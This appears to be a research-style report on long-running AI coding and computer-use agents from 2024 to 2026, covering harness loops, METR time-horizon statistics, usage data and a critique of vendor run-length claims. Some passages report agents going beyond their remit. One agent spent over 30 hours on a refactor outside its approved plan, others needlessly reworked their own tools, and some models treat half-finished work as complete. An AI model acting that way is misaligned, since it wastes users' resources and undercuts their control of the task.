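# Long-running autonomous agent products and the lengthening of their runs, 2024 to 2026

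## What a long-running agent is and how one run works

Between 2024 and 2026, software companies used the term "AI agent" for a language model that uses tools in a loop to reach a goal. The tools are ordinary computer operations, such as reading a file, running a command or clicking a button on a web page. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent takes an instruction, acts, receives the result and acts again until it finishes the task or something stops it. A long-running agent runs for hours, days or weeks, while most early products worked for minutes. Most long-running agents write software, and a smaller group operates a web browser or a whole desktop.

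### One small task, from instruction to stop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes what happens after a user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The tests are short programs that check whether the code in that file behaves as it should.

The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, calls the model, executes its tool calls and determines whether it continues. Before the first call, the harness assembles a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what this prompt contains for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and whether it has network access, any instructions the user has saved, the current directory, and finally the user's message. The auth.ts task then takes four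 model calls.

1. The model responds with a request to run the test suite. The harness runs it, three tests fail, and the harness adds the output to the prompt.
2. With the failures now in the prompt, the model requests the contents of auth.ts and of its test file.
3. The model requests an edit to auth.ts and a second run of the tests. All three pass.
4. The model produces a sentence reporting the fix, with no tool call in it. The harness treats the missing tool call as the signal to stop and returns control to the user.

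In this report, a turn is all the work an agent does between receiving the user's message and stopping. Developers use the word inconsistently. Bolin and Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code use it in this sense, but Anthropic's walk-through counts each round trip between model and tools as a turn. The walk-through's example therefore has four turns, and a limit of two would have stopped the agent before it edited anything.

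No step in this loop depends on elapsed time. A turn ends when the model stops requesting tools, which can happen when the work is complete, when the user needs to answer a question, or when the model wrongly treats half-finished work as complete. Anthropic's software sets no default limit on round trips or spending, and the company warns in its documentation that an open-ended instruction such as "improve this codebase" can lead to a long run. In the auth.ts example, the agent can check its work against the tests instead of relying only on its own judgment. Without such a check, according to the glossary, the agent alone decides when it is finished.

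A longer turn also means a longer prompt. Codex's requests are stateless, meaning the server keeps nothing of the conversation between calls, so the harness sends the entire history every time. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). The harness then sends 55,000 tokens in total over ten steps and about five million over a hundred, because the total grows with the square of the number of steps. OpenAI avoids most of the extra computation through prompt caching, which reuses work already done on the unchanged beginning of the prompt. Bolin explains that with caching, the computation needed to run the model grows in proportion to the conversation's length instead of its square.

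The other limit is the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, which caching does not extend. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, enough to fill the window. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the earlier history with a summary so that work can continue.

If the user complains about the result, the harness appends the complaint to the history and a second turn begins. This continuous history of messages and tool calls is called a session. Claude Code saves each session to a file on disk, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, and the user can reopen it later. A new session starts without the earlier conversation and has only what the user or the agent saved in files.

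A run is everything an agent does on one task, from receiving the instruction to stopping, however many sessions that takes. The auth.ts run fits into one turn of one session, but much longer runs don't. The engineer Osmani (2026) argues in *Long-running Agents* that no context window on the industry's current roadmap could hold 24 hours of work.

If the bug had been somewhere in a thousand files, the agent could have started a subagent, a second agent that does part of the task. The subagent searches in its own context window and returns a summary, so the files it opens don't take up room in the main session's context window. An agent can also run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what its actions can reach. Without one, Claude Code on a user's machine can run any command that the user could run. A sandbox may not cover every tool. Bolin notes that the one in Codex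 applies to the product's own command tool, while tools that the user connects from outside have to enforce their own restrictions. A separate setting, the permission mode, determines which actions need approval beforehand.

### What "long-running" can mean

Osmani finds at least three uses of the term "long-running agent". The first is long-horizon reasoning, where the agent has to get through many interdependent steps and recover from a mistake made ten steps earlier. This depends mostly on the model. The second is long-running execution, which depends mostly on the harness. Here a process stays alive for hours or days and may call the model thousands of times. The third is persistent agency, where an assistant has an identity that outlives any single task and accumulates memories of its user.

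He adds that production systems tend to combine all of these, but an agent can have one without the others. An agent might work through a hundred dependent steps in twenty minutes, while a monitoring agent might run for a week and act twice a day. An assistant that remembers its user's habits for a year may never work for more than a minute at a stretch. So a report that an agent ran for thirty hours is good evidence of how long the process kept running, but much weaker evidence of how difficult its work was. This report covers chains of dependent steps and processes that keep running, not assistants with a lasting role.

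### Where the loop runs, and what the user sees

Every product runs the same cycle of model calls and tool calls. The products differ in where the tool calls take effect, which largely determines what happens when the user leaves.

Some coding agents work on the user's own machine. Claude Code and Codex CLI both began as programs that run in a terminal, the text window where developers type commands. The model usually runs on the provider's servers, but the files and commands are local. The user can watch the work as it happens, press a key to stop it, or type a correction, which Claude Code passes to the model once the current tool calls finish. But the work pauses when the laptop goes to sleep. Anthropic's Remote Control feature lets a user follow and steer a local session from a phone, though the computer still has to stay on.

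Other coding agents work on a provider's servers. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes an agent that, at launch, ran each task in its own cloud container with a copy of the user's code and no internet access. OpenAI let users turn on internet access a few weeks later. The user can close the laptop and come back to a log of what the agent did and a set of changes to review. These changes often arrive as a pull request, a proposal to merge new code into a project. GitHub's Copilot coding agent adds its changes to a draft pull request while it works, so a user who checks partway through can read the code so far as well as the log.

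Early cloud agents differed in how much control users had while away from a running task. When OpenAI launched Codex, it listed as a limitation that users could not correct the agent in the middle of a task. Cursor's *Simplified Pricing, Background Agent and Refreshed Inline Edit* (2025) introduced a Background Agent in its code editor that accepted follow-up messages at any point and let the user take over. In *Jules, our asynchronous coding agent, is now available for everyone*, the blogger and programmer Willison (2025), who finds the word "agent" too vague on its own, welcomed Google's use of "asynchronous coding agent" for this kind of product.

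Codex and Claude Code now both come in local and cloud versions, and a Claude Code user can pull a cloud session into a local terminal and continue it there.

Agents that operate a browser or a desktop use the same loop with different tools. The model receives a screenshot, responds with a click, a scroll or some typing, and receives the next screenshot as the result. With Anthropic's version, the developer has to supply the computer, as Willison explains in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (2024). OpenAI's Operator came with a browser in the cloud, and Willison's *Introducing Operator* describes a chat panel with the live browser beside it.

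A user could not leave Operator alone for long, however. According to *Introducing Operator* (2025), OpenAI trained it to hand over control for logins and payment details and to ask for confirmation before placing an order or sending an email. On sensitive sites such as email and banking, it required close supervision. A user can leave a cloud coding agent alone for an hour because any mistakes stay in a proposed change until somebody merges the pull request, but a grocery order takes effect when Operator clicks the button.

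### From Devin to the goal modes

The startup Cognition announced Devin on 12 March 2024 as the first AI software engineer. Devin worked in a sandbox with a command line, a code editor and a browser, and reported its progress to the user in real time. Wu (2024) wrote in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* that it could carry out tasks requiring thousands of decisions. The same announcement reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of a sample of issues from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports and requests in open-source projects, compared with 1.96% for the best earlier system. That was a large improvement, but the test covered individual issues, so it is little evidence of how Devin would perform on tasks requiring thousands of decisions.

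Anthropic released computer use, the ability to operate a desktop through screenshots, as a public beta on 22 October 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) calls the feature error-prone but reports that early customers were using it for tasks that took dozens and sometimes hundreds of steps. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9%, which rose to 22.0% when Anthropic allowed it more steps.

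Operator followed on 23 January 2025 for US subscribers to OpenAI's Pro plan, and OpenAI folded it into ChatGPT as "ChatGPT agent" on 17 July. Anthropic released Claude Code as a limited research preview on 24 February 2025. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* presented the tool as a collaborator that kept the user "in the loop at every step", not yet as an agent to be left alone. OpenAI released its own terminal agent, Codex CLI, in April.

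Within eleven days in May 2025, four companies offered coding agents that worked in the cloud while the user did something else. Cursor began rolling out Background Agent on 10 May, and OpenAI launched the cloud version of Codex on 16 May. GitHub opened its Copilot coding agent to paying subscribers on 19 May (GitHub, 2025). Google's Jules, first shown in December 2024, entered public beta on 20 May (Korevec, 2025, *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent*) and left beta on 6 August.

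The companies marketed these agents for modest jobs. OpenAI said a typical Codex task took 1 to 30 minutes. GitHub recommended its agent for work of low to medium complexity in well-tested code, and Cursor had found its own useful for small fixes, investigations and first drafts. But the working arrangement had changed, and the user now assigned a task, left, and reviewed the outcome. If an agent can work unsupervised for half an hour, there is no obvious reason it couldn't work for longer, provided that it stays on course.

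Cursor released long-running agents as a research preview on 12 February 2026, aiming to keep models on course during larger tasks. *Introducing Long-running Agents* describes how models on such tasks lose track of the overall aim, stop when the work is partly done, or build on a slightly wrong early assumption until the whole solution is wrong. Cursor's harness makes the agent propose a plan and wait for the user's approval before it writes code. Several agents then check one another's work against that plan. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Long-running agent loop prompt appears after update* confirms that these agents run in the cloud, not in the desktop editor.

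OpenAI's simpler approach is a goal mode, which keeps an agent working across turns until it meets a stated end condition. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, described the first version on 30 April 2026. The user types /goal and an objective. Whenever a turn ends, the harness inserts a prompt that sets the agent back to work, so the user doesn't have to write "continue". On 21 May, OpenAI announced that the feature was no longer experimental and that Codex would keep going "even across hours or days" (quoted in gihyo.jp, 2026). The user can pause, resume or clear the goal. Claude Code also has a /goal command.

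In the version Willison describes, the loop ends when the agent judges the goal complete or uses up its token budget. Goal mode therefore lets the agent continue from one turn to the next without a human, but the model still decides whether the work is done. A user who wants a firmer stopping point has to write one into the goal, such as a set of tests that must pass.

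## How run length is measured

When a developer reports that an agent "worked for nine hours", the figure can refer to several quantities. Suppose a user asks a coding agent at 9:00 to move a shop's payment code to a new library. The agent studies the code for an hour, then starts four subagents, which work in parallel until noon while it waits. At noon it stops to ask a question. The user answers at 13:00, which begins a second turn. The agent spends an hour combining the subagents' work, starts a slow test suite that runs until 18:00, and then reports that the tests pass. The user glances at the log at 11:00 and 15:00. A contractor would have needed three working days for the same job.

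| Quantity | In this example |
|---|---|
| Wall-clock time of the run | 9 hours |
| Longest turn | 5 hours |
| Time during which any agent was working | 4 hours |
| Longest stretch in which no human looked | 3 hours |
| Agent-hours, added up over all agents | 10 hours |
| Tokens, at 2 million per agent-hour | 20 million |
| Human working time for the same task | 24 hours |

The nine-hour figure matters for keeping the servers running, while anyone worried about supervision needs the three-hour figure. The number of tokens largely determines the cost. Human working time is the closest of these to a measure of difficulty, and it would still be 24 hours if a faster model finished the job sooner.

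Waiting can account for most of a long run. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis of Claude Code usage records from spring 2026, describes an agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process. Another ran a scheduled check every ten minutes and produced no output.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how long a task an agent can handle uses human working time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calls it the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

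To find it, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on a set of tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length. The formula that METR (2026) gave in a March post on its modelling assumptions can be rewritten as:

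*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the task's length in human time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original readings for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which imply a β of about 0.8.

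A model's success rate on individual tasks near its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon also does not measure how long an agent can run. METR says this explicitly on its page and adds that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The confusion is still common. Jellyfish Research, for example, cites METR's trend as a reason to expect agents that can run for four hours by the end of 2026.

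METR's estimates have risen quickly. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it put the original GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, OpenAI's o3 at two hours and Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from just under 3 hours to just over 12. METR later put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for that estimate as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra works at METR but does not take the central figure literally. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

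METR published new estimates on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new task set includes much longer and more open-ended work, and the models did worse where success depended on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

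### Why the error bars are so wide

The main problem before November was a shortage of long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the January set, 31 were estimated to take a human at least eight hours. METR had timed people on only five of those and relied on estimates for the other 26. Its March analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length.

The slope of the fitted curve also affects the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been trivial. Such failures flatten the curve, so it crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. When METR changed all the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Excluding publicly available tasks had a larger effect, lowering the horizon to about 7 hours. METR attributed that drop mostly to a few optimisation problems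 on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well.

The trend is more robust than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people.

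A steady doubling time doesn't mean each doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult METR's tasks are for AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

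Most work is messier than METR's tasks, which are mainly self-contained software problems with a clear test of success. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, where the data were often less robust. METR found similar exponential growth in these areas, but the absolute horizons can be very different from those for software.

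### What a 50% horizon implies at higher reliability

A user who leaves an agent alone usually wants a success rate above 50%. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a simple way to convert between success rates. He supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long it would take a human. Success then declines exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life.

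On this constant-hazard model, the horizon for a success rate *p* is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln(*p*) / ln(0.5). Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 5 hours:

- For 80% success, the multiplier is 0.322, which gives about 1.6 hours.
- For 99% success, it is 0.0145, which gives a little over 4 minutes.

An agent that completes a 5-hour task 50% of the time would complete a 10-hour task only 25% of the time, because it would have to succeed at two 5-hour stretches in a row. Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many smaller ones, and that failing any of them means failing the whole task. If so, agents are not very good at recovering from their own mistakes.

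Ord found that his curve fitted METR's early data about as well as the logistic curve did, using one fewer parameter. It fits newer models less well. For GPT-5 it predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, while METR's estimate was 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6 it predicts almost 4 hours, while METR's March fit gives just over 1 hour.

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis that lets the failure rate change as a task goes on. Its extra parameter, *k*, equals 1 when the rate is constant and is lower when the rate falls. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model. The leading ones fell between 0.6 and 0.9, compared with about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the correction in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, describes the models as clustering around 0.6. For the agent with a 5-hour horizon, that value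 makes a large difference:

| Required success rate | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | Falling hazard (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| 80% | 1.6 hours | 45 minutes |
| 90% | 46 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |

The falling-hazard version predicts a higher chance of success on tasks longer than the horizon, such as 35% instead of 25% for a 10-hour task.

The 99% figures are estimates from curves fitted to the data, not direct measurements. The Weibull and logistic curves fit about equally well, but Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long as the logistic's. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

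The data record whether an agent passed tasks of different lengths, not when in a run it went wrong. A falling failure rate therefore doesn't show that an agent becomes safer to leave alone the longer it has been running. Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easier and harder tasks would produce the same pattern even if the failure rate on each task were constant.

### How long agents work in practice

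Usage records measure elapsed time directly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how long turns lasted in interactive Claude Code sessions. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

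It then declined somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returning from holiday swapped hobby projects for more tightly defined work. The newsletter Latent Space interprets the end of the chart as a rebound after Opus 4.6 was released.

Users also supervised differently as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Some of the change may be due to Claude Code's default settings, which require approval, so new users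 start out supervising that way whether they prefer it or not. People who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, and may have been readier to trust the tool from the start.

Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), counted actions instead of minutes in about 400,000 interactive sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. Users whom Anthropic's classifier rated as experts in the task got about 12 actions per prompt, while novices got about five. At four turns a session, a turn in the longest 0.1% would occur about once in 250 sessions.

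Jellyfish Research's figures come from companies that use its software to track engineering work. The median duration was one minute, the 99th percentile 27 minutes and the 99.9th percentile 94 minutes. One minute is the shortest duration its method can record, so the median is consistent with Anthropic's median of 45 seconds. The 94 minutes are roughly double Anthropic's 99.9th percentile, but Jellyfish's data are more recent, its users all work at companies, and its durations include idle gaps.

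Jellyfish Research also concludes that newer models lengthen the longest runs, but its chart supports this only weakly. The 99.9th-percentile run length for Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes soon after release, then settled near 90, within Opus 4.6's range of 70 to 100 minutes.

The human was active for no more than 30% of the time in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile. Turn length alone explains part of that difference, since one minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 94-minute one. The longest turns also produced about 20 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) as turns below the 90th percentile, but they lasted so much longer that they probably produced no more commits per minute.

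### The case for a deployment overhang

Anthropic concluded from its February study that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "significant deployment overhang". Its main evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each model release, which suggests that users were learning to delegate more work to models that could already handle it. Among Anthropic's staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

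The steady growth is reasonable evidence that trust and habit contribute to longer runs, but it isn't enough to estimate the size of the overhang, because the mix of users and tasks was also changing. Users may also adopt a new model gradually, which would smooth out a sudden gain in capability. The staff figures don't separate trust from capability either, since Anthropic released better models during those months.

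Anthropic also compares METR's estimate of nearly 5 hours for Opus 4.5 with its own 99.9th percentile of about 42 minutes, but warns that the two are not directly comparable. Much of the gap could arise because METR counts the time a human would need for the task, while Anthropic counts the time the agent runs. An agent working at five times human speed would finish a 5-hour task in an hour. METR's figure is also the task length at which the model fails half the time, so a user who wants 80% reliability has good reason to hand over shorter tasks. On the falling-hazard estimate, those tasks would take a human about 45 minutes.

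Selection also affects the usage figures, because Anthropic counted only interactive sessions and left out agents started by other programs, which may run with nobody present. Anthropic reported in June that this non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. If those runs are longer than interactive ones, models already exercise more autonomy than the February figures suggest, and the overhang is smaller.

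Data from inside AI companies suggest that capability estimates may be too high for everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal tasks. For the same models, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred those horizons from a general index of AI capability rather than from METR's tests, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But even if the ratios were ten times too large, the METR-style horizons would still be about three or four times as long as the companies' figures, and users who give their agents little autonomy would often be right.

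## What developers claimed about run length, and why they competed on it

Between May 2025 and November 2026, the run lengths developers advertised for their agents grew from seven hours to several days. In usage records from late 2025 and 2026, the median turn lasted a minute or less, so the advertised runs were much longer than ordinary use. Most of the advertised figures come from launch announcements, which often give the number of hours in one sentence with little detail about the work.

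### From seven hours to several days

Anthropic made the first prominent claim on 22 May 2025. *Introducing Claude 4* reported that Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, had tested Claude Opus 4 on an open-source refactor (a restructuring of existing code) that ran "independently for 7 hours". Rakuten's Yusuke Kaji put the run at "nearly seven hours" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025).

Anthropic's customer story *Rakuten accelerates development with Claude Code* gives more detail. The engineer Kenta Naruse asked the agent to add a method for extracting activation vectors (numbers a model computes internally) to vLLM, a large open-source library for running language models. The result matched a reference method with 99.9% numerical accuracy. Naruse wrote no code during the seven hours but gave "occasional guidance", so the agent worked independently only in the sense that it wrote all the code.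 The task sounds more like a new feature than a refactor.

Three more claims followed in September 2025. Replit, whose product builds apps from written descriptions, launched Agent 3 and said in its release notes that the agent could work autonomously for up to 200 minutes "with Live Monitoring" (Replit, 2025). On 15 September, OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) reported that GPT-5-Codex had worked independently for more than seven hours at a time during testing. Later that month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* reported the model "maintaining focus" for more than 30 hours on complex tasks.

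OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (November 2025) says the model worked on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations. OpenAI credited compaction with making such work possible. It trimmed and sped up a video of the model refactoring the Codex CLI code, and did not say whether that job was one of those that ran for more than 24 hours.

Cursor was more specific in February 2026. Its forum thread *Share your experience with Long-running Agents* opens with three jobs that early testers had given its agents. The agents took 36 hours to build a chat platform, 30 to make a mobile version of a web app, and 25 to refactor a login and permissions system.

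After that, developers mostly replaced hours with "days". OpenAI used the word for Codex's goal mode in May, and Anthropic used it for Claude Fable 5 in June. In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could work autonomously for longer than any earlier Claude, but gave no maximum. It described a one-day migration at the payments company Stripe and "over a week of largely autonomous work" in genomics by Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the November release, describes engineering work that ran for days with hundreds or even more than a thousand subagents.

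| Date | Product | Duration claimed | Task | Evidence given | Likely measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 7 hours | New method for vLLM | 99.9% match with a reference method | Wall-clock time of one run, with some guidance |
| Sept 2025 | Agent 3 (Replit) | Up to 200 minutes | None | None | Maximum length of a turn |
| Sept 2025 | GPT-5-Codex (OpenAI) | Over 7 hours | "Large, complex tasks" | Company's own testing | Longest turn |
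| Sept 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Over 30 hours | "Complex, multi-step tasks" | Company's observation, and a customer quote with the same figure | Unclear |
| Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | Over 24 hours | None for this figure | Internal evaluations, edited video | Wall-clock time on one task |
| Feb 2026 | Long-running agents (Cursor) | 25, 30 and 36 hours | Three named projects | One line on each | Wall-clock time of the run |
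| May 2026 | Codex goal mode (OpenAI, quoted by gihyo.jp) | "Hours or days" | None | None | Wall-clock time across turns |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | "Days-long" tasks | None for this phrase | None for this phrase | Unclear, agent time or human time |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Over a week | Genomics research | Comparison with a published model | Elapsed time, with some human input |
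| Sept 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 38 hours, for one customer | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unknown |
| Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | "Days" | "Ambiguous engineering work" | Company's own testing | Wall-clock time, with many subagents |

The 38-hour run reported for Fable 5.1 is unconfirmed, and nothing below depends on it. The table covers four American companies, so it does not show whether Google or Chinese developers competed on run length in the same way.

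### How well the claims hold up

Only the vLLM job, Cursor's three projects and the genomics work have both a stated duration of nearly a day's work or more and a task that an outsider could picture. The vLLM job and the genomics work also have a measure of the result. Anthropic said that the genomics model outperformed one recently published in *Science* while being 100 times smaller, and that it intended to publish the results within months.

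None of the developers counted how often a human stepped in. "Occasional guidance" could mean two or twenty messages in seven hours. The genomics work had "only high-level human input", which might include choosing the research question and making every major decision after it. In *Long-running Agents in Research Preview*, Cursor advertised work "without human intervention", but its agents waited for the user to approve a plan before they started. A user who spends an hour correcting that plan has intervened a good deal, but outside the period Cursor timed.

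The figures in hours are also best cases, or close to it. "Up to" and "more than" describe the longest runs, and no developer gave the share of attempts that lasted that long or succeeded. In Anthropic's own usage study, only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes, one-fortieth of 30 hours. The comparison is imperfect, because the study covered interactive sessions and a 30-hour run could consist of many turns, but it does show that users did not typically get 30-hour runs.

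Anthropic's later marketing supports the same conclusion. In *Working at the frontier* (2026), part of a series of customer interviews, Silas Alberti of Cognition recalled that before Fable 5 an agent could stay on task for "a couple of minutes, maybe an hour". Yet the Sonnet 4.5 announcement had included a testimonial that the model let Cognition's Devin "run longer" and deliver production-ready code. The interview with Rakuten's Kaji is even more awkward, because Rakuten was the source of the original seven-hour claim but now described unattended multi-hour work before Fable 5 as "always a gamble". Kaji explained that a wrong choice at the start could waste hours of the agent's work or make the whole task fail.

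Anthropic had a reason to make its older models look worse when it was selling a new one, so these remarks may exaggerate. But they and the earlier claims could both be true, because an agent can work well for seven hours once and still be unlikely to do so on the next job. If so, the early figures showed what was possible, but customers could not plan around them.

A long duration can even be a symptom of failure. Several users replied to Cursor's request for feedback with runs that had gone on too long:

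- One asked for a large change to how a website's styling was written, and stopped the agent after 30 hours because it was needlessly improving its own tools.
- Another let an agent work for more than 48 hours. The first seven were productive, and the agent then spent over 30 hours on a refactor that was not in the approved plan.
- A third stopped a small feature after three hours and 99 commits. The feature didn't fully work, and 96 of the commits dealt with rare cases in reading web addresses.
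- A fourth reported a run of more than 80 hours that added about 183,000 lines of code, most of them tests.

People who post in a feedback thread are not a random sample, and some of these users liked the product's direction. Still, the 48-hour run would have looked more impressive than any of the three runs in Cursor's announcement if Cursor had listed it by duration alone.

The same problem appears when two models attempt the same task. Samaa TV relayed a launch tester's report that, in physics research, Fable 5 reached nearly the same outcome in 36 hours as GPT-5.5 had in four days, using about a third of the reasoning tokens. A ranking by run length would still put GPT-5.5 first. In the interview with Cursor for Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a tester named Schmidt described leaving Claude Opus in a space-flight simulator for 12 to 16 hours, told to build a rocket and land it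 on the moon. The rocket ran out of fuel, so the model added more, which made the rocket too heavy to leave the atmosphere.

Cursor made what may be the most useful claim in this period, though the claim doesn't include a run length. It reported that its long-running agents produced substantially larger pull requests than its other agents, and that users merged them at comparable rates. This covers a group of runs instead of one, and merging requires somebody to accept the work. But Cursor gave no numbers, and a merge rate doesn't measure how much repair the code needed first.

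### Why run length became a selling point

Companies kept publishing run lengths, even though hours are a poor measure of the work, partly because everyone understands hours, whereas a benchmark score such as 72.5% on SWE-bench needs explaining. VentureBeat led its report on Opus 4 with the seven-hour run, which it called a "marathon performance". When Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, posted that agents had built a web browser in a week without human intervention, the post drew over 6 million views, although he said only that the browser "kind of works". Goldman (2026) remarked that a half-working browser from human engineers would not have got people talking.

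Replit used run length as a measure of autonomy. In a launch post reproduced by TestingCatalog, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called Agent 3 "10× more autonomous" than its predecessor. Marketing AI Institute explained that the factor of ten referred to runtime, which had gone from about 20 minutes to over 200. The longer runtime alone does not show that Agent 3 was ten times more autonomous, because that also depends on what the agent did during the run.

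The timing suggests that the companies watched each other. OpenAI's claim of seven hours matched Anthropic's figure from May, and Anthropic claimed 30 hours within weeks of OpenAI's announcement. TechCrunch's *OpenAI upgrades Codex with a new version of GPT-5* described the September release as part of an effort to make Codex more competitive with Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. This evidence is circumstantial, since companies that test similar models on similar jobs may arrive at similar numbers without any rivalry.

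#### Delegation as time saved

Longer runs are also easier to sell, because they free more of the customer's time. Kaji told Anthropic that an engineer could have five tasks in progress by giving four to Claude Code and concentrating on the fifth. Alberti described going to bed and finding that Fable 5 had worked for eight hours and made actual progress. Kaji liked that the model noticed its own mistakes at two or three in the morning, so that he could sleep. Anthropic compared the one day the agent spent on Stripe's migration with more than two months of work by a whole team.

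The time a user saves depends on how much attention the work needs before and after the run, which these accounts rarely report. One exception is the website builder Base44, which asked Fable 5 to rewrite the main instructions for its product. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Base44 reported that the model worked alone for four hours after about an hour of questions back and forth, and that the result had 90% to 95% of what the team needed. The last 5% to 10% could have taken ten minutes or a week.

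Output figures from companies using the agents are weaker evidence for long runs than their prominence in marketing suggests. Rakuten's average time to release a new feature fell from 24 working days to 5, but the company had reorganised its whole development process around Claude Code, including tests, code review and parallel sessions. OpenAI wrote that its engineers shipped roughly 70% more pull requests since adopting Codex. Both figures compare periods before and after the company adopted the tool, so they don't distinguish the effect of one nine-hour run from that of nine one-hour runs. They also don't account for other changes at the companies between those periods.

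#### Plans and models for long work

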